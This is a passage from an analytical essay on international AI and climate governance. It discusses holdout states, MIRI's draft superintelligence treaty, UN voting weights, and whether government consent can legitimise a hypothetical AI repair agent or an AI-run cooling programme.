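A third kind of problem has a threshold beyond which disaster follows. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* considers a case where the world can stay below the threshold only if China and the United States both cut emissions. If each is confident that enough others will act, cutting serves its own interest. Experiments suggest that people often cooperate in such games, especially if they can talk and watch one another. But when they don't know where the threshold is, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation is unlikely.

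That is discouraging for agreements to restrain AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes uncontrollable. Even so, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A country that thinks it would lose control of such a system gains nothing by building it first.

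*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on enforcing agreements through the chips themselves, models a race between two blocs. It concludes that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a bloc's chance of winning. An agreement is also more stable if it lowers the risk of catastrophe, because a defector gives up that safety. Suppose defecting would raise a bloc's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by 5. The bloc should stay in if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as winning would be good. The repair treaty should be easier to keep together, because a state that quit it would gain no comparable lead over its rivals.

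### The case for binding a holdout

If persuasion and penalties fail, the other states might want to bind the holdout without its consent. Guzman thinks international law relies far too much on consent. Because any state can refuse, new rules have to benefit every affected state, which rules out changes that would help most states a lot and hurt a few slightly.

Suppose cleaner factories would leave one country 10 points worse off and its neighbour 15 points better off. Together they would gain 5 points, but the polluter refuses. If the neighbour pays it 12 points, both end up better off. With nearly 200 countries, working out who owes what to whom becomes very hard. As Guzman recounts, 23 states negotiated the original world trade agreement after the Second World War. By 2012 the World Trade Organization had 153 members, and the talks it had launched in 2001 were nowhere near a deal.

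Consent is also less voluntary than it sounds. Developing countries resisted stronger patent and copyright rules until rich countries made them a condition of joining the WTO. Guzman suggests that the developing countries either accepted the rules in return for better access to markets or had to choose between the rules and exclusion from world trade. An AI treaty that offered poor countries free security repairs only if they also accepted surveillance would raise the same doubt about whether they had freely agreed.

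Helfer describes three ways states already bind others without their specific agreement. They can give a body such as the Security Council the power to make binding decisions, let a majority amend a treaty for everyone, or let a tribunal interpret it more broadly than the members expected. Helfer rejects the usual reply that a state consents to all this when it joins, because a state that dislikes a new duty can still ignore it, whatever procedure it once accepted.

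According to Helfer, binding states that refuse therefore extends the duty to more states, but those that never wanted it are less likely to comply. Helfer argues that this trade-off disappears when the problem gives each state its own reason to comply. For example, if most countries' hospitals bought only equipment that met one security standard, manufacturers everywhere would want to meet it, and a rule binding every state would face little resistance.

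Guzman adds that a rule can be worth having even if states often break it. Armies commit war crimes in most wars, but the ban is worthwhile if it prevents some of them. That argument suits prohibitions better than permission to act. A ban on attacking hospitals may still restrain other states when a holdout ignores it, but a nuclear-armed holdout that rejects a vote to cool its territory may shoot down the aircraft sent to do so.

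Powerful states have also protected themselves when they agreed to majority rule. Helfer cites the International Monetary Fund, where some amendments bind every member, including those that object, once three fifths of the members, with 85% of the voting power, approve. The United States holds about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block such an amendment by itself.

Guzman proposes a modest remedy, which is for states to give more weight to soft law, the non-binding standards that international organizations and tribunals produce. This could work for testing standards or for reports on what an AI has done. But the repair agent needs a right to enter computers, and a non-binding standard can't grant one.

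### What powerful states do instead

Guzman and Helfer hoped that states would find better ways to act together. In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), Krisch examined whether international law was moving away from consent in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. He found that formal law still depended largely on consent, but that states increasingly bypassed formal law through informal and unilateral arrangements, which relied less on consent and were often clearly hierarchical.

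In 1945, an American appeals court held that US competition law could apply to agreements that foreign companies made abroad, if the agreements were meant to affect American imports and did. Countries never agreed on a global competition treaty, but companies everywhere had to consider American law, and later European law. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about forty members, publishes standards for combating terrorism financing and lists countries that fall short. Banks become wary of the listed countries, most of which had no vote on the standards.

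Three areas aren't enough to prove a general rule, and Krisch chose ones where global problems had put treaties under strain. Still, his finding is a warning about what to expect if a treaty demands too much of a great power. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, point to his concern that informal institutions increasingly serve a few powerful states. For the repair agent, this would mean Washington or Beijing declining the treaty and offering its own agent to friendly governments on its own terms. A small country could refuse the offer, but it would have no vote on what the agent did.

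### The positions of September 2026

On September 21, 2026, during the UN's annual gathering of leaders, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. The European Commission joined their call for control of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

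On September 23 the Security Council met on AI at France's initiative. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Council for safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forcing countries to take sides and promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

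Neither speech rules out the repair agent. Under the American position, each ally could invite in an American agent, but apparently a new international body could not run it. The Chinese position implies that no country should have to accept a foreign agent. It also gives other states a way around an American refusal, because they could build their own agent on a downloaded model, which no supplier can withdraw. They would still have to test that model for hidden flaws.

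The two powers are also dealing with each other directly. Xi Jinping travelled to Washington that same week, and the United States then announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could be very useful in a crisis, but the other 191 UN members are not part of those talks.

Britain is trying a middle route through the G20, a group of large economies that it will lead in 2027. At the September meeting its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said he wanted a single set of global safety standards. In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations don't bind anyone. When the United States boycotted the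 2025 summit in Johannesburg, the other members adopted a declaration without it, which the American government was free to ignore. A compact on those terms could encourage beneficial uses of AI, but it couldn't authorize an AI to enter anyone's networks.

### A draft treaty that leaves nobody outside

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, proposes a much tougher response to refusals. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban the largest AI training runs and put large groups of AI chips under international monitoring. The draft is meant as an illustration, and it states that its writers are not experts in international law.

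Under the draft, parties normally couldn't sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-parties. The draft would encourage but not require parties to help detect dangerous AI work in those countries. If there were credible evidence that a non-party was trying to build superintelligence, any party could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. These would be a last resort, and except in emergencies, other steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council would have to come first. A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

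A related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also aims its export controls mainly at states outside the agreement and begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions. It exempts safe, specialized AI such as self-driving cars.

Refusing to sell chips to a country outside the treaty is mostly lawful, because countries have no general right to buy them, though trade agreements may limit such bans. A ban would work only if the countries that supply the technology joined. The most advanced chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. If the United States stayed out, the parties would lose much of their leverage and would face the country with the strongest AI companies.

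The military provisions have a much weaker legal basis. Parties would agree not to treat one another's measured strikes as aggression, but under Article 34 that agreement wouldn't bind a non-party. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but training a model in a data centre is very different from an imminent attack. If a strike amounted to aggression, the treaty couldn't make it lawful, because no treaty can override the ban on aggression.

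MIRI defends these powers by arguing that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. If so, one country that refused to join could endanger everyone, and it would be hard to accept that any country may stay outside. The case for coercion depends almost entirely on MIRI's premise about the danger of a single superintelligence.

But the draft also lets each party decide when to strike, and its executive council reviews the decision only afterwards. With dozens of parties judging uncertain intelligence, the most alarmed one would tend to act first, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Requiring a council vote before any strike would reduce that risk but slow the response somewhat. States would have even more reason to require a vote if an AI agent carried out the sabotage, because the agent might finish before anyone could review the decision.

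### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went ahead without the states it most needs. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. It bans its parties from making, possessing or using nuclear weapons, and it took effect in January 2021 after 50 ratifications, none of which had to come from a state with nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said they would never join and would reject any claim that the treaty was helping to create customary law.

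The treaty's first review conference ended on December 4, 2026. All nine states that have or probably have nuclear weapons boycotted it, as Lederer reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026). The 75 countries that have committed to the treaty called on the nine to keep their weapons under human control and warned of the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command systems. The treaty does not legally bind the nine, which together have about 12,000 warheads.

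Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign behind the treaty, said the conference had nevertheless influenced the nuclear powers. In the previous two weeks, Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had expanded its law on compensating test victims. Neither step reduces the number of warheads, though both matter to the people involved, and the conference may have influenced them.

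Treaties without the great powers have sometimes done better. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, yet the legal trade in them almost disappeared and American policy moved closer to the treaty for years. That influence proved fragile. Russia used mines widely in Ukraine, the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty.

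A treaty can also stall if it needs every important state to join. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not, so it still isn't in force.

The repair treaty could avoid both mistakes. It could take effect once 60 states had ratified it, as long as at least one of them could supply and run the agent. If the treaty didn't name that state, no single government could block it, and the parties wouldn't end up with a mandate that none of them could carry out. A refusal would be harder to solve for the cooling programme. If India, China or the United States refused, the others would have the aircraft and the particles, but using them would change the weather of a country that had told them not to.

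## Whom do the votes of states represent?

If India refuses to join the cooling treaty, its government refuses on behalf of more than 1.4 billion people, whereas Tuvalu's would refuse on behalf of fewer than 10,000. International law treats the two refusals equally, and each country has one vote in the General Assembly. A two-thirds majority of states could therefore represent nearly everyone alive or only a small fraction of them.

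### How few people can carry a vote

The least populous countries could carry a two-thirds vote with less than 9% of humanity. The table uses UN population estimates for mid-2023.

| UN members | Votes of 193 | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 129 least populous, enough to carry a two-thirds vote | 129 | 703 million | 8.7% |
| The 65 least populous, enough to block one | 65 | 76 million | 0.9% |
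| India and China | 2 | 2.86 billion | 35% |
| The 17 most populous | 17 | 5.4 billion | 67% |
| The five permanent members of the Security Council | 5 | 2.05 billion | 25% |

The 129 countries have about half as many people as India, and the 65 have fewer than Germany. Newer figures barely change this. India had 1.47 billion people at the end of 2025 and China 1.42 billion, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*.

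These are extreme cases, and real votes rarely split by size. The 129 states include Sweden, Cuba, Israel and Chad, which seldom agree on contentious issues. A real two-thirds majority would usually represent much more than 8.7% of the population, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

The problem gets worse if a minority can act. Weitzman suggested that a quarter of the votes should be enough to lower the cooling dose, but he assumed that votes followed population. With one vote per state, the 49 least populous members, with about 30 million people or 0.4% of humanity, could lower the dose for everyone.

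The Security Council is unequal in a different way. Most of the people in the Council's five permanent members live in China, and the other four countries have less than 8% of the world's population. France and Britain can each veto a decision on behalf of fewer than 70 million people, while India and every country in Africa and Latin America lack that power. Together with the ten elected members serving in 2026, the permanent members have about 31% of the world's population, so the governments of the other 69% don't have a vote on the Council.

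### Other ways to count

The simplest alternative is to give each state votes in proportion to its population. The 17 most populous countries could then reach a two-thirds majority alone, and India and China together could block any proposal. Tuvalu would have about one vote for every 146,000 that India had.

In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed weighting votes by the square root of population. If n people each vote yes or no at random, the chance that one person's vote decides the result is roughly √(2/(πn)). That is about 1 in 1,250 among a million voters and 1 in 12,500 among a hundred million. Each voter in the larger country has a tenth of the influence, so that country should get ten times as many votes to make up for it. Under this rule India and China would together have about 9% of the votes, and the 129 least populous members about 31%.

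The mathematics assumes that people within a country form their opinions independently. That is doubtful for a cooling programme, because neighbours share the same droughts and often the same news. If most people in each country want the same thing, close national votes are rare, and the case for voting weights more nearly proportional to population gets stronger.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) bases votes mainly on each member's financial quota, which depends largely on the size of its economy. India has under 3% of the votes, fewer than France or Britain. Weighting votes this way makes some sense for a body that lends its members' money, but it suits the cooling programme badly, since the flights would be cheap and the people most at risk from them might be poor.

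The American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed weighting each state's vote in the UN by the average of three percentages: its share of the members' total population, its share of payments to the UN budget, and its share of UN membership, which is 0.52% for every state. An early calculation gave the United States about 9% of the votes and China under 8%. China's share of the regular budget has since risen to about a fifth, so the same formula would now give it nearly 13%, while the United States would still have about 9%. States that wrote such a formula into a treaty would be accepting that votes could shift this much without a new negotiation.

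A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. Most decisions in the Council of the European Union need 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's people. The Montreal Protocol requires majorities among both developing and industrial countries. A proposal called the Binding Triad would let the General Assembly pass binding resolutions with three majorities: of members, of world population and of budget contributions. The United States, China, Japan and Germany pay more than half of the UN's regular budget, so they could together block any resolution on the third count.

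Changing the Assembly's voting rule would mean amending the UN Charter, which requires ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. States negotiating a new cooling treaty could choose a different rule for it.

### One vote on the cooling programme

Suppose all 193 UN members have joined the cooling treaty and are voting on whether to begin the flights. The 54 African states and the 12 Pacific island members vote no, and the other 127 vote yes. The split is invented, but African environment ministers have called for an agreement not to use the technology.

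| How votes count | In favour | If two thirds must agree | If three quarters must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 65.8% | Fails by two votes | Fails |
| By population | 81% | Passes | Passes |
| By square root of population | 71% | Passes | Fails |
| Schwartzberg's formula | About 82% | Passes | Passes |
| Double majority of states and people | 65.8% and 81% | Fails | Fails |

Even if states' opinions stay the same, whether the flights go ahead depends on the voting rule. Schwartzberg's formula gives almost the same result here as weighting votes by population, because the 66 opposing states pay less than 2% of the UN budget. Their small contribution offsets what they gain from the part of the formula that treats states equally.

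Under the current rule, the outcome could depend on Nauru and Tuvalu, which together have only about 22,000 people. If they changed sides, the flights would begin. If votes were weighted by population, their switch would make almost no difference. If China opposed the motion, however, support would fall to 64% when weighted by population and 66% when weighted by the square root of population, and the motion would narrowly fail under both.

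The size of the required majority matters as much as the weighting. Under one vote per state, the 66 opponents can stop the flights only because the treaty requires a two-thirds majority. The Binding Triad requires only simple majorities, so it would let the flights begin even if an entire continent objected.

### The case for equal votes

Article 2 of the UN Charter bases the organization on the "sovereign equality" of its members, which means that they have the same legal standing whatever their size. The best reason to give them equal votes as well is that a small country may have no other protection. Tuvalu can do little except vote, whereas a large country that loses a vote can threaten to cut off trade, buy support for the next vote or refuse to cooperate.

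Small countries may also have more at stake. Kiribati, the Maldives, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu consist almost entirely of low-lying coral islands, and rising seas could leave parts or all of them uninhabitable. Together they have about 707,000 people, less than a hundredth of one percent of humanity. If votes were allotted by population, these countries would almost never affect a decision on global temperature. A bad decision could leave an Indian farmer without his land, which is a great loss, but a Tuvaluan could lose her house, her country and the place where most people speak her language.

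Equal votes also make it harder for one mistaken AI adviser to decide the result. The adviser would have to mislead 65 governments to block a good proposal, whereas misleading India's and China's would be enough if votes were proportional to population.

The argument about exposure has a weakness, though, because some small countries are not very exposed and most exposed people live in larger ones. Monaco and Liechtenstein have the same vote as Tuvalu. Bangladesh also has one vote, although it has about 240 times as many people as the four coral-island countries combined, and many Bangladeshis live on a low river delta. A cooling treaty could protect exposed people more directly by requiring a separate majority among the countries at greatest risk. Governments would argue over which countries to include, but Bangladesh would clearly qualify.

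### Counting governments

The best objection to giving states equal votes is that this counts governments instead of people. A Tuvaluan's share of a vote is about 146,000 times an Indian's, and it is hard to explain to an Indian why her rainfall should matter so much less. Protecting small peoples justifies giving them some extra weight, and perhaps a power to block the worst outcomes, but it probably doesn't justify a ratio that large.

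Weighting by population only partly answers the objection, since each government still casts all of its country's votes together. Suppose three countries of equal size vote on the flights. In two of them, 51% of the people want the programme, and in the third nobody does. If each government follows its majority, the motion passes with two thirds of the votes under any of the population-based rules, although only 34% of the people support it, because the first two governments also cast the votes of the 49% who don't want it. The example also assumes that governments do what most of their people want, which many governments don't try to do.

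A double majority of states and people looks like the most defensible of these rules for starting the flights or raising the dose. It would keep populous countries from imposing the programme on small ones, and a group of small countries from imposing it on most of humanity. Either side could block either step, which is acceptable if too much cooling is much worse than too little. Governments would still cast all the votes, including those counted by population.

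### Power that doesn't come from votes

A country's vote is also worth less if another government can buy it. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that a country's American aid rose by 59% on average while it held an elected seat on the Security Council. The increase suggests that the United States thought the votes were worth paying for, though it doesn't prove that anyone sold one. If the vote on the cooling programme depended on two small states, another government could easily offer them aid too. Giving every state an equal vote might even make votes cheaper to buy, because a grant too small to matter much to India could pay for much of Tuvalu's budget.

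Expertise is just as unevenly spread. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). A government without such a team could vote on the repair agent's list of permitted repairs but couldn't check what the agent had done to its hospitals. It would probably have to rely on the supplier's account.

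Many governments are also new to the subject. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most significant international work on AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never joined a discussion on AI before (quoted in allAfrica, 2026). Countries like these would hold more than half the votes in the General Assembly. They might vote sensibly, but governments with more experience would already have written most of the options.

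Guterres said that power is moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons". Natorski argues that states still make the decisive choices about the agenda, the negotiations and how to carry out international commitments on AI. Both can be right, because governments write the agreements, which so far are mostly non-binding, but a company decides what its model can do and who gets access to it. The country where the company is based can at least pass laws for it, which Barbados can't do in practice.

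### What less powerful states asked for in Barbados

Barbados, which has about 280,000 people, hosted an AI safety summit with the UN in Bridgetown on November 23, 2026. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. She wanted protections that no voting rule would provide. An AI company would have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and her government would have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said the kill switch had to be a condition of buying the models.

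Her neighbours have made similar demands. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports that in September Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, asked for small island states to take part in global AI projects from the start. He also warned that access to the technology would mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of the specialized chips that run AI, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They supported an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. By the time of the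 summit, 32 states had joined Norway and Finland's call for such control, up from 22 in September.

Guterres asked states to develop his proposed framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" and to include all countries, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that can't yet apply them. He will leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue it.

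Gill described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation, so it couldn't authorize the repair agent to enter anyone's computers. But it could make a later vote on the agent less unequal, because a government that can test the agent itself doesn't have to rely on the supplier's claims. Such tests would need to cover local languages too, because a clinic's staff need to understand the agent's warnings before it restarts their machines. allAfrica reported that a UN scientific panel brief, released the day before the summit, found that AI models are still much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African ones and Caribbean creoles.

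None of these requests concerns how states count their votes. Small states already have equal votes in the General Assembly, so they have little reason to ask for a change. But their requests also make sense for the repair agent. If Barbados could stop the agent on every computer in Barbados, it would matter much less whether the country had one vote in 193 or one in thirty thousand.

Giving each country an off switch wouldn't work for the cooling programme, because any one of the 193 countries could then stop it for everyone. Small countries would have to rely on the voting rule instead, so they would need to settle that rule before joining.

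## Does a government's consent count as its people's consent?

Governments will cast the votes on the cooling programme, however states weight them. Whether a vote also represents the farmer under the particles depends on a chain of decisions. Voters choose a government, the government joins a treaty, the treaty sets up a body to run the programme, and the body instructs an AI system. If every step holds, the result is popular authorization, which comes from the people affected and not only from their governments. Most people alive today cannot freely choose their government, so for them the chain fails at the first step.

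### Most people can't vote their government out

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries' elections, courts and freedoms. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to sort 179 countries into four types.

| Type of government at the end of 2025 | Countries | Share of the world's people | Examples |
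|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy (fair elections, and courts and a legislature that restrain the government) | 31 | 7% | Denmark, Japan |
| Electoral democracy (fair elections, weaker restraints) | 56 | 19% | Brazil, United States |
| Electoral autocracy (elections that don't give voters a fair choice) | 57 | 46% | India, Pakistan |
| Closed autocracy (no real multiparty elections) | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia |

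About 74% of people, or six billion, live in autocracies. The number with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, according to Our World in Data. India accounts for most of that fall, but many Indians would dispute calling their country an autocracy, since the governing party lost its majority in the 2024 election. If India counted as a democracy, the autocracies' share would drop to about 56%. Nord and colleagues list 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that they could belong on either side.

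On either count, more than half of humanity has a government that it can't reliably remove. Democracies also couldn't by themselves reach the 129 votes needed for a two-thirds majority of the UN's members. There are 87 democracies, and there would be fewer than 110 even if all the small states that V-Dem doesn't rate were democracies too.

An autocratic government's approval of the repair agent is weak evidence that its people agree. But overriding its refusal wouldn't give the people any more say, because they would have no vote on the agent either. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, argues that a state's independence is valuable for what it does for its citizens, including letting them govern themselves. International law can respect citizens' capacity for self-government even while an authoritarian government suppresses it, because they may use it later.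 This is a reason to give an autocracy's refusal more weight than its approval.

### How a democratic government says yes

Voters in a democracy rarely choose a government for its position on treaties. Suppose a party that promises to join the cooling treaty wins 52% of the vote, but 40% of its voters oppose the treaty and chose the party because it would lower taxes. If everyone who voted for other parties also opposes the treaty, only about 31% of voters want it, but the government can still claim a mandate to join.

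Ratification is supposed to provide a further check. In the United States, the House of Representatives has no vote on treaties, and the Senate can approve one only with two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block it. The 17 least populous states, with about 7% of Americans, elect 34 senators. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of approval.

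US presidents often avoid the Senate by making executive agreements, which account for more than nine in ten of the international agreements the United States has made since the Second World War. Many rest on a law Congress passed earlier, so legislators had some part in them, while others rely on the president's own powers. Barack Obama accepted the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. The United States left it in 2020 under Donald Trump, rejoined in 2021 under Joe Biden, and left again in January 2026 after Trump's return. Leaving the Paris Agreement has no immediate physical effect, but if a country that supplied most of the aircraft for a cooling programme withdrew, the warming could return.

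Legislators may also fail to use the powers they have. V-Dem's measure of how much Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century.

The British government can ratify a treaty without Parliament's approval. Under a 2010 law, the government shows the text to both houses and can normally ratify it if neither objects within 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it, but the law doesn't guarantee it a debate or a vote. The House of Lords can only make the government explain why it still wants to ratify. In January 2024 the Lords voted to delay a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, and the government ratified it that April.

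A treaty doesn't change British law by itself, however, so Parliament would probably have to pass an act before a foreign AI agent could patch a computer in Leeds. Flights over the Atlantic to cool the climate might not need an act. Members of Parliament could therefore have less say over the flights, which they might only get a chance to object to, even though nobody could avoid the effects and a computer's owner might be able to decline a patch.

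Other countries usually don't have to check whether a government followed its own rules on consenting to a treaty. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that broke those rules can escape the treaty on that ground only if the breach was obvious and the rule was fundamentally important. This lets governments rely on one another's signatures, but it also means a ratification can be valid abroad even if the government sidestepped its legislature at home. The cooling treaty could prevent this by accepting a democracy's ratification only with a recorded vote of its elected legislature.

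### The pesticide that Congress hadn't voted on

A legislature that approves a treaty hasn't necessarily approved what the treaty's members decide later. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit faced this problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case about methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted the treaty to require industrial countries to stop producing and consuming the gas by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical.

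For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses, including up to 7,659 tonnes of new production. They also told governments to allow new production only if existing stocks weren't enough. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tonnes, although the country's stockpile appeared to be at least as large as the year's whole allowance. The NRDC, an environmental group, sued, and its expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of skin cancer.

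The NRDC lost because the court held that the parties' decisions weren't law under the Clean Air Act, so even a rule that broke them would be lawful in the United States. The judges reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would have given an international body the power to make law, or allowed a treaty to be changed without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. They avoided ruling on whether the Constitution permits that by treating the decisions as political commitments, which other countries could enforce only through negotiation. They imagined a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, and said nobody would think the agreement had changed American law.

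The ruling is fairly narrow. Congress had written the Protocol into American law together with any "adjustments" the parties adopt, but both sides agreed that these decisions weren't adjustments, so the D.C. Circuit didn't decide whether a court must enforce one. In a concurring opinion, Judge Harry Edwards also stressed that the decisions filled a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting unclear words in it.

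The court had a good argument based on popular consent. Americans had elected the senators who approved the Protocol and the Congress that wrote it into law, but no legislator had voted on the rule about stocks. But the ruling also meant that other countries couldn't count on American courts to hold the government to what its diplomats had accepted.

The repair treaty would have the same problem. If its members later added a new kind of repair, American computer-crime law might still forbid that repair in Ohio. Congress could approve each addition, which would be slow, or approve certain kinds in advance, as it did with adjustments. Advance approval would be easier to defend if those kinds were narrowly defined.

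### What reaches the AI

The AI system adds another link to the chain, which now runs from voters to government, treaty, treaty body and AI. If each of these four links has a 90% chance of preserving what people wanted, all four will preserve it about 66% of the time. At 80% per link, that falls to 41%. Real failures aren't independent, and an error at one link may be corrected at another, but a longer chain has more places where what people wanted can be lost.

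Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that even in a democracy, much of what officials do never comes to a vote, and the public's influence eventually becomes "so attenuated as to be merely nominal". The public has less influence over international bodies, and would have even less over an AI that adjusted the cooling dose every hour.

A precise mandate reduces the problem by leaving the AI little to decide, as when it may close only the security holes on a list. Under a vague mandate, the AI would decide almost everything that matters. Voters would also need some way to follow the AI's reasons.

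### Why Buchanan and Keohane want more than consent

Given these weaknesses, consent alone seems a poor test of whether an institution has the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a government that is illegitimate at home cannot make an institution legitimate by consenting to it. They reject requiring every state's consent, even as a way to protect weak countries from strong ones, because tyrannies could then veto which institutions count as legitimate. They add that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than within them.

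Counting only the consent of democracies is better but not enough. As with the WTO, joining may not be fully voluntary. A small democracy would have little choice but to join the repair treaty if banks and insurers stopped dealing with countries that refused the agent. Their consent also doesn't make an institution answerable to people elsewhere. Democracies tend to be richer, and a group of them could approve a cooling dose that suits their own farmers but dries out a country whose people can't vote.

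Giving everyone on earth an equal say would solve that problem in principle, but there is no global legislature or shared public debate, and people haven't agreed that they want a common government. A federation built from existing states couldn't confer legitimacy either, because many of those states are undemocratic.

Buchanan and Keohane propose a more complicated standard for the time being. It still requires the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights, because an institution without it is presumably illegitimate. But an institution can be legitimate even if a few of these democracies refuse. If a democracy is fighting an unjust war, for example, its objection doesn't make the body trying to restrain it illegitimate. The standard's other conditions concern what the institution does.

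| Condition | What it requires | Repair agent | Cooling programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution doesn't persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights such as physical security and subsistence | Officials stop any kind of repair that endangers patients | Officials change or end a programme that keeps ruining a region's harvests |
| Comparative benefit | No workable alternative does much better | National technicians couldn't do nearly as well alone | Cutting emissions and adapting to the heat wouldn't do much better |
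| Institutional integrity | Conduct matches the institution's own rules and goals | The agent leaves alone the files it has promised not to read | The dose stays below the published limit |
| Openness to revision | Outsiders can get the information they need to challenge its goals and its rules of accountability | Independent teams can examine the logs | Independent scientists can examine the data and dispute the target |

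An institution's claim to rule gets stronger the more of these conditions it meets. It might fail one and still be legitimate if the alternatives were bad enough. Buchanan and Keohane give an example of poor integrity, the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food while it was under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

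Outsiders may not be able to measure an institution's benefit or integrity directly, but they can tell whether it answers questions. If it keeps withholding the information they need, Buchanan and Keohane would presume it illegitimate. The repair agent has a good reason to keep some information secret, since a public list of unpatched hospitals would help attackers. Publishing the logs ninety days after each repair would probably meet the standard, but keeping them secret permanently would not.

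An advantage of this standard is that people can check much of it while the AI is running. But an institution can meet it without asking for the consent of the people under it. Buchanan and Keohane don't think legitimacy currently requires everyone affected to take part in judging an institution's goals. The farmer still wouldn't get a vote, though he would get data and have critics working on his behalf.

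### What consent is for

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives consent a larger role in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015). He holds that states are still by far the best means of making large-scale power accountable to people, so people's say in international decisions must come mostly through their governments. His ideal is a fair association of democratic states, so the governments that consent must represent their people. Experts may have some independence as long as they serve the aims that states set. Negotiations must also be fair, which rules out pressure from great differences in wealth or military power, such as a donor threatening a small state's aid to make it sign the cooling treaty.

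Christiano also limits states' freedom to refuse, because he holds that they have a moral duty to cooperate on certain aims, including security, the relief of severe poverty and the avoidance of environmental catastrophe. Martí, another legal philosopher, describes the result as sovereignty that depends on meeting such aims. India would then be wrong to ignore dangerous warming, but it could still reject this cooling programme, because states can reasonably disagree about how to prevent a catastrophe. If a fair process did approve the programme, that approval could, on Christiano's theory, permit an agent to impose burdens that it normally may not, because legitimate authorities can sometimes grant such permission.

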